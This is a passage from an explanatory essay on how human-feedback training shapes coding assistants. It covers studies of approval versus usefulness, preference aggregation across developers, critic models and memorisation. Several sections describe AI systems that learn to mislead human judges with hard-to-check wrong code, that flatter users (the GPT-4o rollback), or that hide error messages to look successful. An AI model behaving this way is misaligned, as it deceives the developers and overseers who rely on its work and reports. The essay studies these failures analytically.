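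People can also prefer a model that helps them less. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 participants, again mostly students, 35 minutes to solve programming tasks with one of seven models or no assistant. People without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average. Those using CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, while those using the smaller CodeLlama-7b took 10 seconds longer. But participants accepted only 5% of the larger model's suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller one's, and rated the larger model as less helpful.

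They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language. Its chat version also took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the others, which annoyed people but didn't measurably slow them down. Neither the 64-second saving nor the gap in acceptance was statistically significant, so the evidence that approval and usefulness diverge is only suggestive.

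The survival of accepted suggestions matched the time savings better than acceptance did. Accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b were more likely than those from CodeLlama-7b to remain in the code over the next minute. Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance was the better guide, but they were looking at how productive people felt. So survival may be the better measure of how much an assistant helps people, and acceptance of how they feel about it.

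### Wen and colleagues' experiment

None of these studies trained a model on the judgments it measured. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came close to doing this, then tested whether people had become worse at spotting the model's mistakes.

For the programming half of the study, they used problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, on correct solutions. They needed a reward that resembled human approval, but had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model. In a pilot, people had checked programs by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. So they gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. The easiest tests were the ones that the fine-tuned model's programs passed most often.

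This stand-in was quite realistic by one measure. It correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, better than the full set of tests did (0.49) and nearly as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

Ten students with Python experience judged the results, chosen from an initial 20 because they passed a trial round. They had up to 10 minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. They did not know whether it came from the model before or after training. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for a correct and confident verdict. They defined a program as correct if it passed all the problem's tests, and measured false positives only on problems that both models got wrong.

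| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 18.3 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms. The paper's abstract writes the increase as "18.3%", without specifying percentage points. Approval rose by 14.3 points, while correctness hardly changed. The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 before training, and writing slightly more tests.

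#### What the misleading code looked like

The judge usually wrote three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. This could happen even when the trained model's program was further from correct. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the judge's tests.

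The model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Judges who couldn't follow the logic therefore relied on their own tests, on which the model did well.

The trained model also avoided the mistakes that judges look for first. In one problem, a cinema clerk with no money in the till has to give change to a queue of customers. The original model's program looked at the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and the judge spotted this at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it didn't contain this mistake. The judge wrote five tests and approved the program after it passed them all.

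Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the full set of tests. It became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This result suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

They tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

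### How far to trust the result

The paper's title refers to RLHF, but the programming reward used test results, and no person gave feedback on the outputs during training. The experiment is therefore evidence about a reward with the same blind spots as human judges, while a real reward model would have other blind spots.

The setting was also artificial. Ten minutes is short for a difficult puzzle, and the judges used most of it, so more time might have helped them. But developers often approve code much faster. The false positive rates also came from only ten judges and roughly 100 problems. Nine of the ten judges made more mistakes after the training, so one or two gullible people are unlikely to have caused the result.

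The model had 7 billion parameters and is now old. A stronger model would solve many of these puzzles, leaving fewer wrong programs to approve, but those that remained would be on harder problems, where errors are harder to spot. It is unclear which effect is larger. Developers also now give their assistants much harder work than APPS puzzles.

#### The audit

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more damaging objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the original study's code and reran part of its other half, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Wen and colleagues had reported an even larger increase in false positives in that half, from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

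Chandna and colleagues found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model hadn't seen the stories. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound right without learning to answer correctly. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They tested only one of the two reward models and did not repeat the study with human judges.

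The programming half has a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain why the programs were hard to read. But they say in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the audit that includes a reply from the original team, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

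Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular training software, and that real judges can't check long documents either. The second point is reasonable for the reward model, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that answers the question. The story half of the study is therefore weak evidence about normal training. The programming half is stronger evidence, but nobody appears to have repeated it with human judges.

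#### Weak tests without human judges

Newer work on weak tests gives some reason for optimism. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models from three families on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed flat during training in two families and fell in the third. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and in the largest group of errors Zhang found no sign that they had learned to cheat.

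So a model trained on a reward that misses some errors doesn't always learn to exploit that weakness. However, Zhang's results concern wrong programs that passed the tests, while Wen and colleagues measured whether wrong programs fooled people. The same number of wrong programs could pass the tests even as their errors became harder for people to spot.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Chandna and colleagues say that training on human feedback has already rewarded models for misleading people in commercial products, where the feedback came from users rather than paid annotators.

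The best-known case is outside coding. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automatic evaluations and A/B tests. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

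The A/B tests failed for the reason the first table illustrates. They measured how much users liked the new model, and users liked it. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the votes. But the flattery appeared in a real product from a leading laboratory, so some of the objections to artificial experiments don't apply here.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment that also didn't involve coding. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received a perfect rating, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims, used more empty rhetoric and more often misled people with statements that were technically true.

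A flattering coding assistant would do the most harm when the developer is mistaken. If she wrongly insists that the shop still ships orders over $50 for free, an assistant that has learned to agree will restore the old threshold in the code, and she will probably approve the change.

### What the developer can't see

A developer using a coding agent may not see the evidence she needs to judge its work. The agent can run dozens of commands in the background, and she might read only its summary and the final changes. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically what RLHF would reward in that situation.

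Their main example is an agent that installs software. If the installation fails, the agent can send the error message to /dev/null, a special file that discards everything written to it. The developer then sees a clean log and has to guess what happened. Lang and colleagues assume that she compares outcomes as in the Bradley-Terry model, but by how good she expects them to be given what she saw:

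$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what happened, $o(s)$ is the part she sees, $B(s' \mid o(s))$ is the probability she gives to each possible explanation $s'$, and $G(s')$ is how good that outcome would be for her. $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is therefore how good the agent's work looks to her, and standard RLHF trains the agent to increase it.

Suppose that when she sees a clean log, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The values below are invented.

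| What the agent did | True value | What she sees | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed the software quietly | 1 | Clean log | 0.4 |
| Failed and showed the error | −1 | Error message | −1 |
| Failed and hid the error | −2 | Clean log | 0.4 |
| Installed it and printed a long log as proof | 0.7 | Long log | 0.7 |

A clean log looks worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 to the developer, whether or not it hides an error. Hiding the error is the worst outcome for her, because she will discover the failure later without the message that explains it. But hiding it looks 1.4 points better to her than reporting it, so under the Bradley-Terry model she would prefer the hidden error 80% of the time. If she could see what actually happened, she would prefer it only 27% of the time.

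The last row has the opposite problem. Reading the long log wastes her time, so the agent's work is worth less to her, but the log reassures her, so training favours it over the quiet installation. Lang and colleagues call the first failure "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification".

They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF settles on a policy that isn't truly the best. The core of the argument is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy's work and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average of how good it looks. Let $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which the developer overestimates the work, and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

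$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi).$$

The policy that RLHF selects looks at least as good as the truly best policy. If it is actually worse, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger than the same gap for the best policy. The developer must therefore overestimate its work more than the best policy's, underestimate it less, or both. This argument does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

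The result depends on what the developer believes. In the example, RLHF favors hiding the error only if she thinks a clean log means success more than a third of the time. If she knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly, the apparent value of its work would match the true value on average, and RLHF would select the right policy. Lang and colleagues rightly call this case unrealistic. It is especially so when the vendor updates the model every few hours.

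They also consider having the laboratory model what the developer could and couldn't see, and correct the reward accordingly. This sometimes recovers her true preferences, but in other cases several sets of preferences fit her feedback equally well, and the laboratory can't tell which set is hers by collecting more feedback of the same kind. The correction also requires the laboratory to know her beliefs.

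The theory makes strong assumptions, including unlimited comparisons and a single judge with fixed values, so it can't predict how often agents will hide errors. It offers one explanation for the inaccurate self-reports in Tang and colleagues' sessions, although an agent that lost track of its work would also produce some of them.

### Running the code before voting

An obvious remedy is to show the judge what the code does. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to a programming request. The site runs both programs, and users can try the resulting web page or game, edit the code and rerun it before they vote. It shows the two results only when both are ready, so nobody votes for a model just because it was faster.

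In five months, the site collected more than 14,000 conversations. About 4,700 of them had at least two turns, a vote and a program that ran. Zhuo and colleagues asked AI models to predict the votes, and most did so better when they were also given the results of running the code, such as screenshots.

This shows that voters used information in the results. It doesn't show that they were right, because the votes themselves were the standard. Researchers could check whether voters were right by having people judge the same programs with and without running them, then comparing both sets of verdicts with thorough tests. The site's ranking also counts a vote that both programs are bad as a tie, so two broken programs affect it the same way as two equally good ones.

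Running the code should help most with failures that are visible on the screen. A developer who asks for a photo gallery and gets a blank page will notice, but if her checkout page charges the wrong shipping on one kind of order, she will notice only if she tries such an order. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study could also run the programs, and they still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong ones.

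The example with obvious and subtle errors suggests why. Suppose running the code lets developers catch every obvious error but no more of the subtle ones than before. The false positive rate before training falls from 30% to 23%. If training still raises the share of subtle errors to 63%, the rate after training is 44%, only slightly better than the 48% when developers don't run the code.

### AI critics

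Catching subtle errors requires better tests or a better reviewer, and an AI critic might provide both. According to Liu and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code and explain them to the people who supply feedback for RLHF. The training code contained deliberately inserted bugs, so the errors were already known. CriticGPT shows people where to look, but they still make the decision.

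Suppose a critic persuades developers to reject half of the wrong functions they would otherwise approve, but its false alarms also make them reject a tenth of the correct ones. In the example after training, approval would fall from 73% to 58%, and the share of approved functions that are wrong would fall from 26% to 16%. The feedback would improve even though approval fell, so a vendor that judged the critic by approval rate would wrongly conclude that it was harmful.

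Liu and colleagues' own comparison of people and models gives some idea of where a critic would have helped in 2024:

| Question | Three developers | Best AI model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 68.9% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Security | 59.7% | 99.5% |

A critic could have pointed out most of the security vulnerabilities that developers missed. The 99.5% figure is probably too high, though, because an AI model wrote the secure version in each pair and an automatic scanner found the original flaw. A critic would often have misled people about correctness, which they already judged better than it did. Models have since become much better at programming, so the gap in judging correctness has probably narrowed or reversed.

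Critic models also have biases. Liu and colleagues trained two models to choose the correct program from a pair without comments, then restored the comments. Accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. The researchers suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing. An assistant trained with such a critic could learn to write reassuring comments, much as GitHub's completion model learned to pad its code with comments.

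The choice of critic also matters. A small model rated 27% of its own first drafts satisfactory, while a larger model from the same family did so for 18%. The larger model may simply be a better critic, but Liu and colleagues note that AI judges tend to favour their own work. A vendor would therefore do better to use a critic that differs from the assistant, and to keep checking a sample of approved code with tests that neither model has seen.

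## Whose preferences the assistant learns

A good enough test or critic can determine whether a function returns the right median, but not whether it should have a comment on every line, because developers disagree about that and none of them is wrong. When an assistant learns from many developers at once, training has to combine their conflicting preferences into one reward.

### How much developers disagree

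Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, measured the disagreement directly. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. The two solutions in each pair solve the same problem but differ in one of four respects. They hired 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. Each pair was rated by three of them on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no neutral option.

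| What differs between the solutions | Average gap between two experts' ratings |
|---|---|
| Amount of commenting | 1.93 |
| Division into smaller functions | 1.81 |
| Growth of running time and memory with larger inputs | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |

On commenting, the experts differed by about as much as two people picking ratings at random, who would differ by 1.94 points on average. This comparison is rough, because the experts may not have used all six ratings equally often. The two versions in each pair also differed sharply in how heavily they were commented. A small model created the commented versions by rewriting sparsely commented code, and in one example it added comments explaining almost every line of a short Fibonacci function. Developers might agree more about moderate amounts of commenting.

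Some of the disagreement comes from circumstances rather than taste. In a separate survey of 25 software engineers, Mokhova and colleagues found that all four choices depend on the requirements of the company or project. When they looked closely at 20 of the disputed pairs on running time and memory, they found that some experts had assumed things the problem didn't mention, such as whether the average or worst case matters more. Two developers who disagree about a function might therefore agree if they were working on the same project.

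### What one reward does with a split

Suppose 60% of developers prefer short code without comments and 40% prefer commented code. The Bradley-Terry formula fits this with a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model writes both styles equally often, training under the KL penalty changes the odds of short code to

$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 58 to 1, so the trained assistant writes short code 98% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other splits and penalties.

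| Developers who prefer short code | Short code at β = 1 | Short code at β = 0.5 | Short code at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

With $\beta = 1$ the assistant reproduces the vote, and with a weaker penalty the majority takes nearly everything.

Writing short code 98% of the time may be reasonable if the assistant can't tell who is asking. It gives developers the style they prefer on about 60% of requests, while a 60–40 mixture of short and longer code would do so on only 52%. But developers who prefer longer code get short code almost every time. An assistant that knew each developer's taste could satisfy all of them.

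The reward would also be the same if every developer were nearly indifferent and picked short code 60% of the time, because the comparisons would look identical. Yet this population needs two styles, whereas nearly indifferent developers would be fairly happy with either.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested what happens to a minority when a lab trains one reward model on everyone's choices. They had GPT-4 simulate users from two groups that preferred different kinds of answers to general requests. When the groups were the same size, the reward model predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When one group was twice as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Simulated users probably have more consistent tastes than real ones, so the effect on real developers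 may be weaker.

They also prove that the loss to a group has a minimum size, which grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive and as the KL penalty weakens. The proof assumes a simple linear reward, but its conclusion agrees with the table above.

### Preference learning as a vote

With more than two styles, the result depends on how the training combines the comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows how this works for any "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as which developer is judging or which project she has in mind.

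They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after an old voting rule:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible outputs and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$. The Borda count is therefore an output's average win rate.

The reason is that the best-fitting scores $\hat{u}$ must give each output the same total of predicted wins as it has of actual wins:

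$$\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

The left side increases with $\hat{u}(a)$, so one output scores higher than another only if its average win rate is higher.

For example, suppose developers rank three styles: bare code, lightly commented code and heavily commented code. Sixty percent like bare code best, then light comments, then heavy ones. The other 40% like light comments best, then heavy ones, then bare code.

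| Style | Against bare | Against light | Against heavy | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Light comments | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Heavy comments | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Bare code beats each of the other styles head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner in voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that RLHF can fail to favor such a winner. That happens here because the fitted score for light comments is about 0.3 higher than for bare code. At $\beta = 0.1$, with equal starting odds, the assistant would write light comments about 95% of the time.

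Light comments may well be the better outcome, since they are nobody's last choice. A laboratory should worry more about how easily the result changes with the outputs it chooses to compare. If it never shows anyone heavily commented code, only the 60–40 vote between bare code and light comments remains, and the assistant writes bare code 98% of the time, even though no developer has changed her mind.

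The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and an equal chance of comparing any pair of outputs, and neither assumption holds for a real assistant. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites an objection by Dai and Fleisig that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast number of possible outputs and changes while the laboratory collects the votes. The Borda count therefore shows the general direction in which training pushes an assistant, but it can't predict exactly what the assistant will do.

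#### Votes don't show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate another problem using the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most students a little and hurts a few badly.

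A coding assistant could do the same with explanations. Suppose that reading an explanation wastes one minute of an experienced developer's time and saves a novice 20 minutes. If 80% of developers are experienced, explanations save 3.2 minutes per developer on average. But 80% of the votes are against them, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the assistant would give an explanation about once in a million requests.

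More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because a vote against an explanation looks the same whether the explanation takes up a minute or an hour of the voter's time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also find that the learned order is usually right if the differences between judgments are random noise of the same kind for every output. Errors from carelessness should therefore mostly cancel out, but a systematic difference between novices and experts won't.

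If strong preferences counted for more, people would have a reason to exaggerate. The Borda count already rewards some dishonesty. In the example with three styles, the 60% could get bare code by pretending to like light comments least, which would reduce the win rate of light comments to 40%. A paid labeller with strong opinions could do this, but it is less likely with acceptance data, because a developer would have to accept code she doesn't want in her own project.

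Laboratories can at least detect these splits. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each output a range of scores, which is wide where people disagree. They tested the method on a dataset in which some people had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and only 53% for the two combined. The method detected the disagreement without data on which criterion each person had used. On coding requests, a laboratory could take a wide range as a sign that the assistant should follow the project's conventions on comments or ask.

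### Who supplies the feedback

So far, each percentage has stood for a share of developers, but training counts feedback. As Chakraborty and colleagues show, what a single reward learns is an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the feedback each group supplies:

$$p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$$

Here $p_u$ is the probability that a member of group $u$ prefers one output to another, and $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback.

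In behavioural feedback, a developer's share of the signal depends on how much they use the assistant. If 20% of developers each produce five times as many events as each of the others, they supply 56% of the signal. Suppose 80% of these heavy users prefer short code, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 48% of developers then prefer short code, but 62% of events favour it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the assistant would write short code 31% of the time if each developer counted equally, and 99% of the time if each event did.

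The vendor could correct this by giving every developer the same total weight. That isn't obviously fairer, since heavy users have more at stake, and the reactions of someone who has used the assistant twice are noisy evidence of what she wants. But the vendor should choose the weighting deliberately rather than let the way the logs were stored determine it.

The preferences of **novices** could count for too little if they use the assistant less than professionals do and so give less feedback. They could count for too much if novices use it constantly and accept most of what it writes, because novices could then supply a large share of the approvals despite being the least able to judge the code. *DPO-F+* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which students in an introductory course understood model-written code and its explanation only 32.5% of the time.

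**Firms that opt out** of sharing their data have no weight in what the assistant learns. A bank or a hospital has more reason to opt out than a hobbyist does, so an assistant could learn mostly from public and personal projects and then be used on a payment system. Reweighting can't fix this, because there is no data from these firms to reweight. The vendor could instead pay developers who have worked in such firms to compare outputs on invented projects, which would capture some of the developers' habits but not the firms' code.

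**People who left** are the easiest to overlook, because their departure can make the assistant look more successful. Suppose the assistant always writes short code, and 60 of its 100 users like that. If half of the other 40 cancel their subscriptions, 60 of the remaining 80 like short code. Approval has risen from 60% to 75% although the assistant hasn't changed. The next round of training would favour short code even more, and more of the minority might leave. A vendor can look for this by tracking cancellations alongside approval and asking people why they left.

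Colleagues and customers who never use the assistant are missing from the data as well.

### Weighting people by reliability

Equal weights don't suit every question. If one developer finds most bugs and another guesses, it makes sense to trust the first one more. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation*, designed a way of doing this. Several people mark each line of a program as correct or wrong. Each person $i$ has a reliability $p_i$, the probability that her mark is right. Starting from even odds, the probability that the line is correct is

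$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \epsilon_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is 1 if she marked the line correct and −1 if she marked it wrong.

Suppose three people with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 vote "correct", "correct" and "wrong" on a line of code. The first two votes multiply the odds that the line is correct by 4 and 2.33. The third person is wrong 70% of the time, so her "wrong" vote is evidence that the line is correct and multiplies the odds by another 2.33. The odds come to about 22 to 1, a probability of 0.96. If she had voted "correct", the probability would have been 0.80.

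Wong and Tan began estimating each person's reliability with 19 questions whose answers they already knew, and raised or lowered the estimate after each response. The reward for a program was the share of its lines judged correct in a vote weighted by reliability. The method used no learned reward model, so it is RLHF only in the broad sense.

The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all three voters test the faulty one-line median only on the list 1, 2, 3, they will make the same mistake, and the formula will count their agreement as strong evidence. Padding a program also raises its reward without fixing its errors. A program with one fatal error in two lines scores 0.5, but adding eight harmless lines raises the score to 0.9.

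In the experiment, ten students of varying skill judged solutions to 15 problems for each model. On HumanEval, eight of the 17 models improved, and the average success rate on the first attempt rose by 0.2 percentage points, or about a third of one exercise. These gains are too small to show much. Wong and Tan also compared their method only with the untrained models, so the experiment can't show that weighting the votes works better than counting them equally.

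The idea is still sound for bugs. Function B returns the wrong median for a list of even length no matter who reads it, so a lab can check people's answers and learn whom to trust.

Questions of taste have no such answer key. Suppose a laboratory used the majority's choice instead, and ten developers voted on comments, six against and four in favour. After enough questions, the six might have reliabilities of 0.9 and the four reliabilities of 0.1. The formula, meant to filter out errors, would then count the minority's four votes for comments as four more votes against them, giving near certainty that comments are bad.

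Some questions fall in between. Whether a function is fast enough has a right answer once someone specifies the input size, so reliable experts may disagree because they are imagining different inputs.

### Serving more than one taste

#### A compromise

The simplest remedy is to look for an output most people can accept, such as code with light comments. This takes no extra work if the laboratory includes such outputs in its comparisons, since they tend to score well under the Borda count.

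But some choices allow no compromise, such as whether a project indents its code with tabs or spaces, since mixing them in one file is worse than using either. Compromises can also be mediocre for everyone. A medium-length explanation may be too long for an expert and too short for a novice.

#### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst:

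$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r_u(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. The laboratory usually doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it starts with several reward models. It assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Then, at every step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy to raise that reward.

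In one test with simulated users, a policy trained on feedback with a ten-to-one majority beat the untrained model 55% of the time by the majority's standards but only 45% by the minority's. The max-min policy beat it 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. The majority also did slightly better under max-min, but a difference that small means little with only 50 test prompts.

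Another of their tests had 80% of users preferring positive film reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive, wordy reviews, and the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an easy case because the two wishes are compatible. When they conflict, protecting the minority costs the majority something, as in this calculation for a choice between two incompatible styles:

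| Approach | Majority gets its style | Minority gets its style | All requests, 60–40 split | All requests, 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's style | 100% | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The assistant knows each developer's taste | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The max-min rule ignores how large the groups are, so a tenth of developers could make the assistant's answers worse for everybody else on half of their requests. That might be right when the minority would otherwise suffer serious harm, for example blind developers whose screen readers can't cope with a certain layout, but it is hard to defend for code comments. The method also requires specifying the number of groups. Chakraborty and colleagues used two, and their algorithm sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds, but two options on each of Mokhova and colleagues' four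 axes would make 16 groups. *MPO* (2025) also notes practical limitations of the max-min method, and instead trains models separately and then mixes them.

#### Separate models

A vendor could train a separate policy for each kind of developer or each organisation. Fang and colleagues built such a system for code repair, in which a model explains what is wrong with a program and how to fix it. They wrote seven criteria, such as conciseness and completeness, and interpreted each differently for novices and experienced developers. For example, concise feedback for a novice uses simple words and short sentences, while concise feedback for an experienced developer leads with the code change and leaves out obvious context.

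For the novice model, they started with 53 beginners' solutions to three exercises and had three AI models write feedback on them. They counted feedback as preferred if the repaired code passed its tests and GPT-4 rated the feedback at least 4 out of 5 on average across the criteria. They then trained with DPO and an added score from a small reward model. This score is supposed to make clear preferences count for more than near-ties, but the published formula appears to do the reverse, because it adds the score gap to the policy's own margin, and a larger total margin produces a smaller update.

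The new method nonetheless did better than ordinary DPO. On the novice exercises, the share of repairs that passed at the first attempt was 8.4% for the untrained model, 10.9% after ordinary DPO and 14.2% with the new method. On 300 real issues from open-source projects, the three versions solved 6, 15 and 20. The difference between 15 and 20 could easily be due to chance.

The larger weakness is that the training used no developers' preferences. GPT-4 used the same criteria to choose the training examples and to score the results. A different AI model also favoured the new method over ordinary DPO, by 56% to 43%, but that still isn't a developer's judgment. The study suggests that a laboratory can train models to follow different descriptions of what novices and experts need, but novices and experts would have to judge whether those descriptions are right.

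Training separate models also leaves less data for each one. Fang and colleagues suggest using code reviews, and a large company may have years of them, but a team of five has very few. One developer's needs may also change within a day, from short code for a prototype in the morning to full documentation for a public library in the afternoon, so a single profile of her preferences would not suit both tasks.

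#### Written instructions

A project can instead state its conventions, such as "comment only public functions", in a file that the assistant reads with every request. This fits the evidence that many preferences are specific to projects rather than to individual developers. It also takes little effort, and a team can change the file in a minute, whereas changing a model requires new training.

Instructions also make RLHF itself work better, because they make hidden context visible to the reward model. Developers who disagree about code comments probably agree that the assistant should follow the instruction file. If the reward model's input includes that file, the model no longer has to average the two camps' preferences and can learn to give a higher score to whichever output follows the instructions. The existing code also provides some of this context, since code full of comments strongly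 suggests that its owner likes them.

The main doubt is whether the assistant will comply, because agents often violated constraints in Tang and colleagues' sessions and models often missed at least one of Zhong and colleagues' style instructions.

Mokhova and colleagues identified a possible cause. They asked models which of two styles they preferred, first described in words and then shown as code. Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a small version of GPT-5, made matching choices only 25–35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A model might choose "minimal commenting" in words and then pick the heavily commented program. Asking both questions in one conversation, or adding examples, didn't help much. A model that can't connect the description of a style with the code will have trouble both choosing a style consistently and following instructions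 about style, although these are different tasks and the models tested are no longer the newest.

Training can teach the general model what nearly all developers want, such as code that works and does no more than they asked, and a team's instruction file can cover its other stated preferences. For preferences the team has never put into words, the edits it accepts may be the only evidence.

### What the model can reveal about its users

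Learning from developers also means training on their code, and a model can reproduce code it was trained on. This is one reason a firm might opt out.

Pappu and colleagues measured the risk at each stage of RLHF. They used 6,554 Python programs written by another AI model, so no real person's data was at risk. They planted file paths containing invented names in some programs to imitate personal information. They gave the trained model the beginning of a program and counted the rest as memorised if the model reproduced it almost exactly and a control model that had never seen the program did not.

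| How the model met the data | Programs memorised | Planted file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Only through the reward model | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning (a relative of DPO) | 18.2–19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model protects the data because it passes on only a score for each output, which can hold very little of a program's text. Direct preference learning lacks this protection because it trains the assistant on the programs themselves. This is a risk for anyone building personal models the way Fang and colleagues did, and a model trained directly on one firm's code should probably stay inside that firm.

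Another of their tests resembles systems that learn from live reactions. The policy received the programs only as prompts, much as an assistant receives a developer's open file, and was rewarded for its own continuations. Even after 70 passes through the data, it had memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts. This is encouraging, but a small share of a very large number of prompts could still include a password.

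RLHF is less effective at removing what a model has already memorised. After reinforcement learning, the model retained 43–47% of the 319 programs it had memorised in fine-tuning. It reproduced 54.8% of the file paths after fine-tuning, the same share after reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty, and 12.6% with a very weak one. But a vendor can't safely rely on a penalty that weak, because it also lets the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

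## What approval leaves out: developers' interests and other people

Even if a vendor solved the problem of conflicting tastes and every developer approved of her assistant's work, she could still be mistaken about whether it was good for her, because her preferences can differ from her interests. The assistant's code would also affect people whose reactions never enter the training data, such as the colleague who reviews it and the shopper whose card it charges.

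### Feeling faster

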